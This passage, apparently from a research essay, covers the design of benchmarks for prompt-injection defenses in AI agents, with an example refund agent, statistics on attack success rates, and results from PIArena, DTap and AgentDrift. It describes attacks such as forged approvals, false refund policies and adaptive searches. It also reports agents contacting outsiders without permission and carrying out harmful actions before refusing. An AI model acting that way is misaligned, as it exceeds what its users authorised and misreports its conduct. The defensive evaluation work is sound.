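Suppose automatically processing a genuine refund is worth $20 to a company, and a fraudulent refund costs it $900. The agent should then issue refunds automatically only if fewer than about 2.2% of claims are false. If the company caps each automatic refund at $100, that threshold rises to about 16.7%. The cap reduces the harm from each mistake, even though the agent is no better at recognizing fraud. The share of false claims may rise once attackers learn that such claims succeed, so the company would also need to limit the total number of automatic refunds.

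OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends this approach. It compares an agent to a customer service employee. Some customers will inevitably deceive the employee, so the employer limits the refunds the employee can give. OpenAI considers spotting a well-developed injection as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. ChatGPT therefore checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and if so, either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

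David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, reaches a similar conclusion for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, a database mistakes a user's input for a command, and developers can prevent this by keeping input and commands strictly separate. Language models have no such separation, so David C advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of expecting a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

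A defense can therefore be worthwhile without stopping every attack, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that their argument doesn't make defenses futile. But it counts against the claim that a general-purpose agent is secure because it passed a list of tests.

### Defining security by context

One could define what makes an action secure and count anything that violates the definition, instead of listing attacks. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions. The command must come from an authorized source, the agent's overall objective must be permitted, each action must serve that objective, and information may flow only where the system's permissions allow. All four must hold at every step, including in later sessions that use the agent's memory.

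In the paper, one author examined 45 attacker goals from AgentDojo and WASP and thought of a plausible legitimate reason for each. For instance, a user might split $30,000 into several transfers to pay a deposit while staying under a daily limit. This shows that a list of forbidden actions can't separate attacks from legitimate requests unless it also accounts for who authorized each action. The objection is weaker against the benchmarks themselves, because AgentDojo pairs every attacker goal with a user's task, which supplies some of that context.

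The four conditions don't mention an attack's wording, so they can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but they are hard to apply. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) specifies five "oracle functions", idealized sources of the information that a perfect check would need. One identifies which inputs the agent treated as instructions, and another determines whether an action serves the user's objective. The researchers accept that perfect versions may not exist in practice. If a true and a false claim of approval look identical to the agent, a real check that sees only the same evidence can't tell them apart, as an oracle could.

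Their formal definition also has a gap. It lets an agent follow text from an unauthorized source if the resulting action serves the user's objective, since otherwise the agent couldn't follow a recipe from a website. But the formula already requires every action to serve that objective, so the condition on sources excludes nothing more. In one of their examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's saved payment cards to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, but the condition on sources would allow it because the purchase serves the user's objective. Similarly, the formula catches the false refund policy only if "serving the objective" includes paying the right amount, and checking that requires knowing the right amount.

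### What a taxonomy can cover

A taxonomy can have a place for every attack and still miss important differences between them. Any fully described attack fits one of the 512 profiles in Chang and colleagues' scheme, but an email that merely asserts an approval would probably have the same profile as one that forges a message from the user. Yet the search, which relied heavily on forged messages, did far better against Claude Sonnet 4.6 than the original emails.

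Chang and colleagues could add a dimension for whose words the attacker imitates. It would meet their own criteria, because a defense against forged messages has to check different evidence. But there is no reason to expect it to be the last dimension needed. David C notes that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. In a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI describes the places where an agent might encounter one as "effectively unbounded". No list can therefore cover every wording and pretext an attacker might use.

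The outcomes that a particular system must prevent are easier to list because the system has a limited set of tools and permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends asking what authority untrusted content can cause the agent to exercise, as well as whether the system can block the text. For the marketplace agent, the forbidden outcomes might include a refund above the amount in the order record and a payment to an account that isn't the buyer's. An evaluator can check for either without knowing how the attacker caused it. Each listed outcome has to specify what makes the action unauthorized, since a refund or a payment is often what the user wants.

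Stating a forbidden outcome can also help the agent directly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contained two requests. The agent had permission to carry out the first but not the second, which was to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. No attacker was trying to get around the rule, so these results don't show how well the rule would work against a forged approval.

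A list of outcomes is only as complete as its writers' understanding of the system, and some harms are hard to express as a rule. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* points out that blocking unapproved recipients doesn't stop an agent from telling an approved one too much. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that people may also disagree about what is appropriate. Even a complete list specifies only what a test should check for, not how hard the attackers should try.

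## How to design a benchmark that exposes its own gaps

A benchmark cannot contain every attack, but its designers can show readers which attacks are missing. They can start from one system and the outcomes it must prevent, then record which ways of causing those outcomes they have tried. Steps 1, 2 and 4 of the procedure in the table draw on the checklists that Chang and colleagues wrote for developers of benchmarks, defenses and applications.

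| Step | What to publish | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system, the attacker and the forbidden outcomes | Tools, permissions, memory and trusted sources; what the attacker can write and see; a check for each outcome | Coverage |
| 2. Label each test case by the properties of its attack | The number of cases in each category and combination | Coverage |
| 3. Report each category separately | Successes, cases and an interval for each category, including the worst | Neither, but a weak category can't disappear into an average |
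| 4. List what is missing | Each untested combination, with the reason | Coverage (it shows the gap but doesn't close it) |
| 5. Include harmless instructions | Utility on tasks that require the agent to follow them | Neither, but it exposes defenses that block everything |
| 6. Run an adaptive attacker | ASR at several budgets; the attacker's model, knowledge and feedback | Effort |

### The steps applied to a refund agent

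Suppose the marketplace agent can issue refunds and write to both parties. The attacker is a buyer who can write only in the dispute evidence and learns only whether the money arrived. The forbidden outcomes are an excessive refund, a payment to someone else's account, and perhaps a message that reveals another customer's data. Code can check the payment log for the first two. To detect the third, evaluators can plant a unique string in the other customers' records and search outgoing messages for it.

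These checks should examine what the agent did, not what it reported. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents built with two common toolkits often carried out a harmful action before refusing to do it. Someone who read only the final reply would count that as a failed attack.

The system description also determines which attacks are possible. If the refund agent keeps no memory between disputes, an attack can't change it permanently. If the system treats all buyer evidence as untrusted, this attacker can't use a trusted source. Under both conditions, two of the nine dimensions in Chang and colleagues' taxonomy have only one possible category each, which leaves 113 of the 144 category pairs. Evaluators should measure coverage against those 113.

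Chang and colleagues' automatic annotator labeled 1,049 cases for $0.91 with GPT-5.6 Luna, but borderline cases need a written rule. In one contest attack, the harmful action depended on a sum having a certain answer, and the attacker supplied a sum that did. The model labeled the attack conditional, while the human label was unconditional because the condition was already met. A benchmark should publish its rules for such cases because they change the coverage figures.

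Under the checklist, benchmark developers should give a reason for each deliberate exclusion, such as a design choice or a limit of the test environment, and name any properties they can't determine. For the refund agent, lasting changes are impossible. Attacks split between two evidence files may be possible but untested, and how to classify hidden text in a PDF may be unclear until someone checks what the staff can see. Without an explanation, an empty cell in a coverage table could mean any of the three.

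Defense developers have a similar checklist for stating where their defense intervenes, what it needs to know about the system, which categories they tested and which they consider out of scope. *TRACER* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, comes close to this. It states that its training and test attacks deliberately share the same families, with some new wordings in the test, so the results don't show robustness to arbitrary attacks.

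To test how agents handle harmless instructions, evaluators can use tasks like AgentDyn's, in which the agent has to follow a third party's instructions. A stricter test would pair each attack with a harmless version of the same task. For example, the user could ask the agent to follow the document that says where to send a report in one version, and ask only for a summary of it in the other. The score would be the share of pairs in which the agent acts correctly both times, so an agent that always obeys or always refuses would score zero. The two versions have to differ in something the agent can observe, or no agent could get both right.

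A benchmark for detectors also needs harmless prompts that resemble attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses two separate injection test sets, only one of which includes such prompts. Comparing a detector's scores on the two sets shows how much they depend on the kind of harmless text in the test.

Evaluators should also run the benchmark with no defense, to check that the ASR isn't already near zero, and with a deliberately crude defense. If the crude defense gets a perfect score, the benchmark can't show that a better one is more secure. In a study cited by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a simple filter cut the ASR to zero on four public agent benchmarks, and they concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening.

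### What zero successes can show

Suppose evaluators test 40 independent cases of one kind of attack and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{40}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

If 40 attack attempts all fail, evaluators can rule out a success rate above about 7% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 5%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper bound. To get the bound below 1%, evaluators would need 299 cases without a successful attack.

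The bound applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. An agent could resist all forty instruction overrides and still accept every false refund policy.

It also assumes that the cases are independent, but they often aren't in benchmarks that combine tasks with goals. Suppose the 40 cases combine each of eight attacker goals with five user tasks, and success depends entirely on the goal. Then there are only eight independent results, and the upper bound is 31%.

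Pooling categories can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If evaluators test ten kinds of attack with 40 cases each and see no successes, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.7% for that mix but 7.2% for each kind. To be 95% confident about all ten kinds at once, they need to raise the bound for each kind to about 12%.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show how much it can matter to report attack types separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in chat, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. If nine-tenths of the attacks in a combined test had been direct, the overall failure rate would have been about 0.4%.

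Picking the highest of several noisy ASRs exaggerates the ASR of the worst category. If ten categories all had a true ASR of 10%, with 40 cases each, the highest measured rate would be about 18% on average. Evaluators should therefore retest the apparently worst category on new cases. If every case has a version in each category, they can also report the share of cases in which at least one kind of attack worked, much as Tramèr and Boneh did for images.

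### Success within several attempts

As CAISI's repeated attacks showed, the benefit of trying again depends on how vulnerability varies between cases. If case $i$ has a success probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the expected share of $n$ cases broken within $k$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Two systems with the same ASR on the first attempt can differ greatly on later attempts. The table compares two invented systems with Claude Opus 4.5, whose figures are Gray Swan's results as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

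| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 5% chance | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| A tenth of the cases have a 50% chance, the rest have none | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

In the second system, every successful attack comes from a few weak cases. The developers could eliminate the measured vulnerability by fixing those cases, and further attempts on the others would fail. In the first system, the developers have no particular case to fix, and a persistent attacker will break nearly every case.

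Opus 4.5 falls between the two. If every case had the same 4.7% chance of being broken on each attempt, attackers would have broken 38% of cases within ten attempts and 99% within 100. They actually broke 63% within 100, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. A single-attempt ASR would not have shown this variation or the high success rate of persistent attackers.

Making 25 attempts at each of 40 cases improves the estimate of each $p_i$, but there are still only 40 cases for judging how the system would do on others.

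The formula doesn't fit an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure. For these attacks, evaluators should plot the share of broken cases against the number of queries and state what the attacker sees after each attempt, since an attacker can learn more from 100 attempts if it sees a detector's score each time. The attacker's budget also includes the attacking model, its knowledge of the defense, the number of restarts and any human labor.

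### Testing on a kind of attack the defense has never met

Unlike a list of the missing kinds of attack, a held-out-category test can provide some evidence of how a defense would do against them. Developers build the defense without one kind of attack, freeze it, and then test it on that kind. They have to exclude that kind from the training data, from any examples in prompts, and from the tests they use to set thresholds or choose between versions.

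For a category $c$, they can compare this defense with one developed on all the categories:

$$\text{gap}_c = \text{ASR}_c^{\text{developed without } c} - \text{ASR}_c^{\text{developed with } c}$$

A large gap means that the defense relies on prior exposure to the attack category, so it is less likely to stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A small gap is reassuring only if the ASR is also low, because a defense that fails on both familiar and unfamiliar categories will also have a small gap.

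Simple versions of this test already exist, mostly for detectors. Fomin compared removing one dataset at a time from the training data with removing a whole category of attack. Removing the whole category lowered accuracy on harmful requests from 71.1% to 44.6%, but barely changed it on indirect injections (62.3% to 61.6%). On the emails from LLMail-Inject, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points when the other indirect injections were removed too. Fomin found that datasets within a category often differed from each other more than the categories did. It is therefore hard to judge how difficult the test is from the name of the held-out category.

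*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluates a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. The detector was trained on three of four attack families at a time and tested on the fourth. It caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms. But all four families had the same goal, and the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool. The result is good evidence that the detector can handle new methods of stealing a system prompt, but little evidence that it can handle attacks with other goals.

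*BASIS* (2026) trained a detector on each of six kinds of injection and tested it on all six. The detectors transferred fairly well to unfamiliar kinds, typically with a log-loss (a penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions) between 0.15 and 0.27. A detector trained on a mix of all six did much better, at 0.03 to 0.04. However, the six kinds differ mainly in how they package an instruction, for example with a false notice that the task is complete. None of them adapted to the detector.

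*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses a narrower version that leaves out an attack family only when setting the detector's threshold. At the standard setting, the detector's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was only 0.45 to 0.49, no better than that of the simpler method it was compared with.

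There is less evidence for whole agents. *CAITLYN* (2026) has language models write new defenses after seeing examples of successful attacks. The benchmark has 200 cases in nine families, but the four defenses kept for the full agent test all came from attacks that had the agent download and run code. Several other families still succeeded partly or completely. They were in effect held out, since none of the defenses came from them.

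Mou and colleagues also held out three styles of injection, but found little benefit from the attack training. No published study appears to have developed an agent defense without any examples of task tampering and then run an adaptive search for task tampering attacks, so this stricter test is a proposal. For the refund agent, the developers could use overrides, encoded text and hidden text, and a separate team could prepare false policies and false order totals for the final test.

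The test has practical problems. The underlying model's original training data may have included the held-out category of attack, and designers can't forget an attack they have read about. It would therefore help if the separate team kept its choice of category secret until the defense was frozen, or used attacks that became known only afterwards. The test also works only once, because once developers revise their defense in response to the results, the category is no longer held out. Fomin's simple classifiers took minutes to retrain for each test, but retraining a large model for each category could be prohibitively expensive.

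### PIArena and DTap

PIArena, a platform by Geng and colleagues, lets researchers combine attacks, defenses and datasets through a common interface. Its adaptive attacker has a language model rewrite the injection in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. If none of these works, the attacker revises them, making the text subtler if the defense detected it and more forceful if the model ignored it. AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, gives its attacker only a count of successes as feedback.

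These are average results over 13 datasets, with the small model Qwen3-4B as the target:

| Defense | Plain instruction | Combined template | Adaptive attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 11% | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 4% | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| DataFilter | 37% | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PIGuard | 27% | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |

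A developer who saw only the template results would choose PISanitizer, which removes injected text from the input, over SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections. PISanitizer has a lower attack success rate (ASR) on those tests and doesn't reduce utility. Under the adaptive attack, however, its ASR is 86%, compared with 21% for SecAlign++. Attention Tracker, a detector, stops nearly all attacks but makes the model almost useless.

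PIArena mainly addresses the effort gap. Most of its own cases involve a document and a question, with no tools, and the attacker's goals are phishing links, advertising, false notices that access is blocked, and fake system failures. One additional test covers task tampering by planting false facts in documents the model uses to answer questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defense and 44% to 82% of the time with seven of the eight defenses. The eighth, Attention Tracker, kept it to 1%, but its utility on that dataset was 0% even without an attack.

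DTap does more to broaden coverage. Chen and colleagues derived over 4,000 malicious goals from more than 60 security policies and regulations. They built over 50 simulated applications in 14 areas, including finance, medicine and travel. The benchmark has 1,998 indirect attacks, 1,878 attacks by the user and 2,806 harmless tasks. The attacker can also combine several injections that may each look harmless alone.

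Attack success rates (ASR) vary by area, as expected for such different tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 25.2% for indirect attacks, ranging from 0% in research to 56.0% in coding. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR in Google's agent toolkit ranged from 13.9% on Windows tasks to 84.2% in travel.

Chen and colleagues adapted DTap's attacks only to a stand-in agent, such as one based on GPT-5.1, which an automated attacker had up to ten rounds to break. They then froze successful attacks and replayed them against the other agents. This makes the comparison repeatable, but an agent may resist the frozen attacks and still fall to ones written for it. Selecting attacks that beat the stand-in probably also makes similar agents look worse. To test a new defense as hard as the stand-in, evaluators would have to run the automated attacker against that defense, which the platform allows.

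### AgentDrift's step-by-step labels

Pinjari and Saint-Germain's AgentDrift dataset tests monitors that look for signs of an attack in records of an agent's actions. It has 12,536 synthetic runs, with a label on each of their 71,024 steps. A step can be harmless, contain an injection that the agent later obeys, contain an injection that the agent refuses, or serve the attacker. A monitor therefore has to find where the attack entered and which actions it affected. An operator would need to know both to undo the damage.

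Pinjari and Saint-Germain divide successful attacks into three patterns. They tested a simple classifier that uses only surface features of the runs:

| Pattern | What happens after the injection | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | Every later step serves the attacker | 88.0% |
| Partial hijack | One or two steps serve the attacker, then the agent resumes the user's task | 8.2% |
| Delayed execution | The agent continues normally, takes one harmful step, then resumes the user's task | 23.1% |

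The classifier caught 55.4% of attacks overall. On a benchmark with only full hijacks, it would have looked quite good.

AgentDrift also includes 1,500 runs in which the agent resisted an attack and 1,500 in which legitimate content resembles one. The classifier flagged the resisted attacks nearly twice as often as ordinary runs, which is a mistake if it is meant to detect harm rather than attempts.

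The step labels help close a coverage gap in tests of monitors, but they do not address the effort gap. The runs are fixed, so no attacker can respond to the monitor, and one open model generated them all. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked 1,200 runs by hand and measured how repetitive the generated attacks were, but they do not certify the dataset for classifying attackers' goals.

### Held-out attacks and planned updates

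After its contest, Gray Swan kept most of the successful attacks private. Dziemian explains that the UK and US government institutes received the full dataset. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open models, and can use those attacks for training. The attacks a company didn't receive can still be used to test its later models.

Gray Swan also planned quarterly updates with new contests, scenarios and models. Reflection had reported five further rounds by August 2026, more than a quarterly schedule required. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform for agents with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

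It is less clear whether each round produced an updated public benchmark. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists no posts between the original results on March 18, 2026 and an August 17 article about misleading claims by security vendors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, lists 19 contests as the source of its attacks, but the benchmark items are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the prompt injection scenarios have changed.

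New contests mostly address the effort gap, since participants keep looking for better attacks on the latest models. They address the coverage gap only if the organizers add new goals, channels or kinds of harm. Keeping attacks secret makes it harder for developers to fit a defense to the test, but it closes neither gap.

### What stronger tests cost

Adaptive tests are harder to repeat than static ones. The search involves chance, and the company behind the attacking model may change or withdraw it. A search method may also be better suited to attacking one defense than another, so a difference in their ASRs doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in security. Evaluators can run several searches and save the attacks they find. Others can then replay those attacks to check the original result, but replaying them against a new defense is only a static test.

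DTap's broad coverage required about 16,000 hours of work by 17 specialists over 20 months, plus $120,000 for access to models. A small research group can't do this for every defense, which is one reason to choose a single system and a short list of forbidden outcomes.

If tests are secret, readers can't look for faulty success checks, which *Semantic Overlays* found even in public benchmarks, or sort the attacks into categories themselves. Gray Swan also sells security testing and monitoring, so readers have good reason to want independent confirmation. The two government institutes can provide it for the original contest because they have all the data. A benchmark can also keep its attack texts private while publishing its scoring code, the number of cases in each category and the results without an attack or a defense.

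Publishing a taxonomy or an attack generator lets developers train defenses on it. For example, they could train a defense on thousands of conditional attacks related to the user's task, which Chang and colleagues' generator can produce. That might make agents safer against such attacks, but the generator would no longer be an independent test of that defense.

Private attackers can have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker the company built because its latest models already did very well on common robustness tests. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust, and the direct attacks it generated succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. If Sol trained against GPT-Red or an earlier version of it, that rate mainly shows how well Sol resists a familiar attacker.

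Developers can also game a coverage figure. In principle, six weak cases could cover all 144 pairs of categories in the taxonomy. A coverage table should therefore give the number of cases for each combination and their attack success rate without a defense. Evaluators could publish most categories for developers to work on, keep at least one private for the final test, and replace it after each use.
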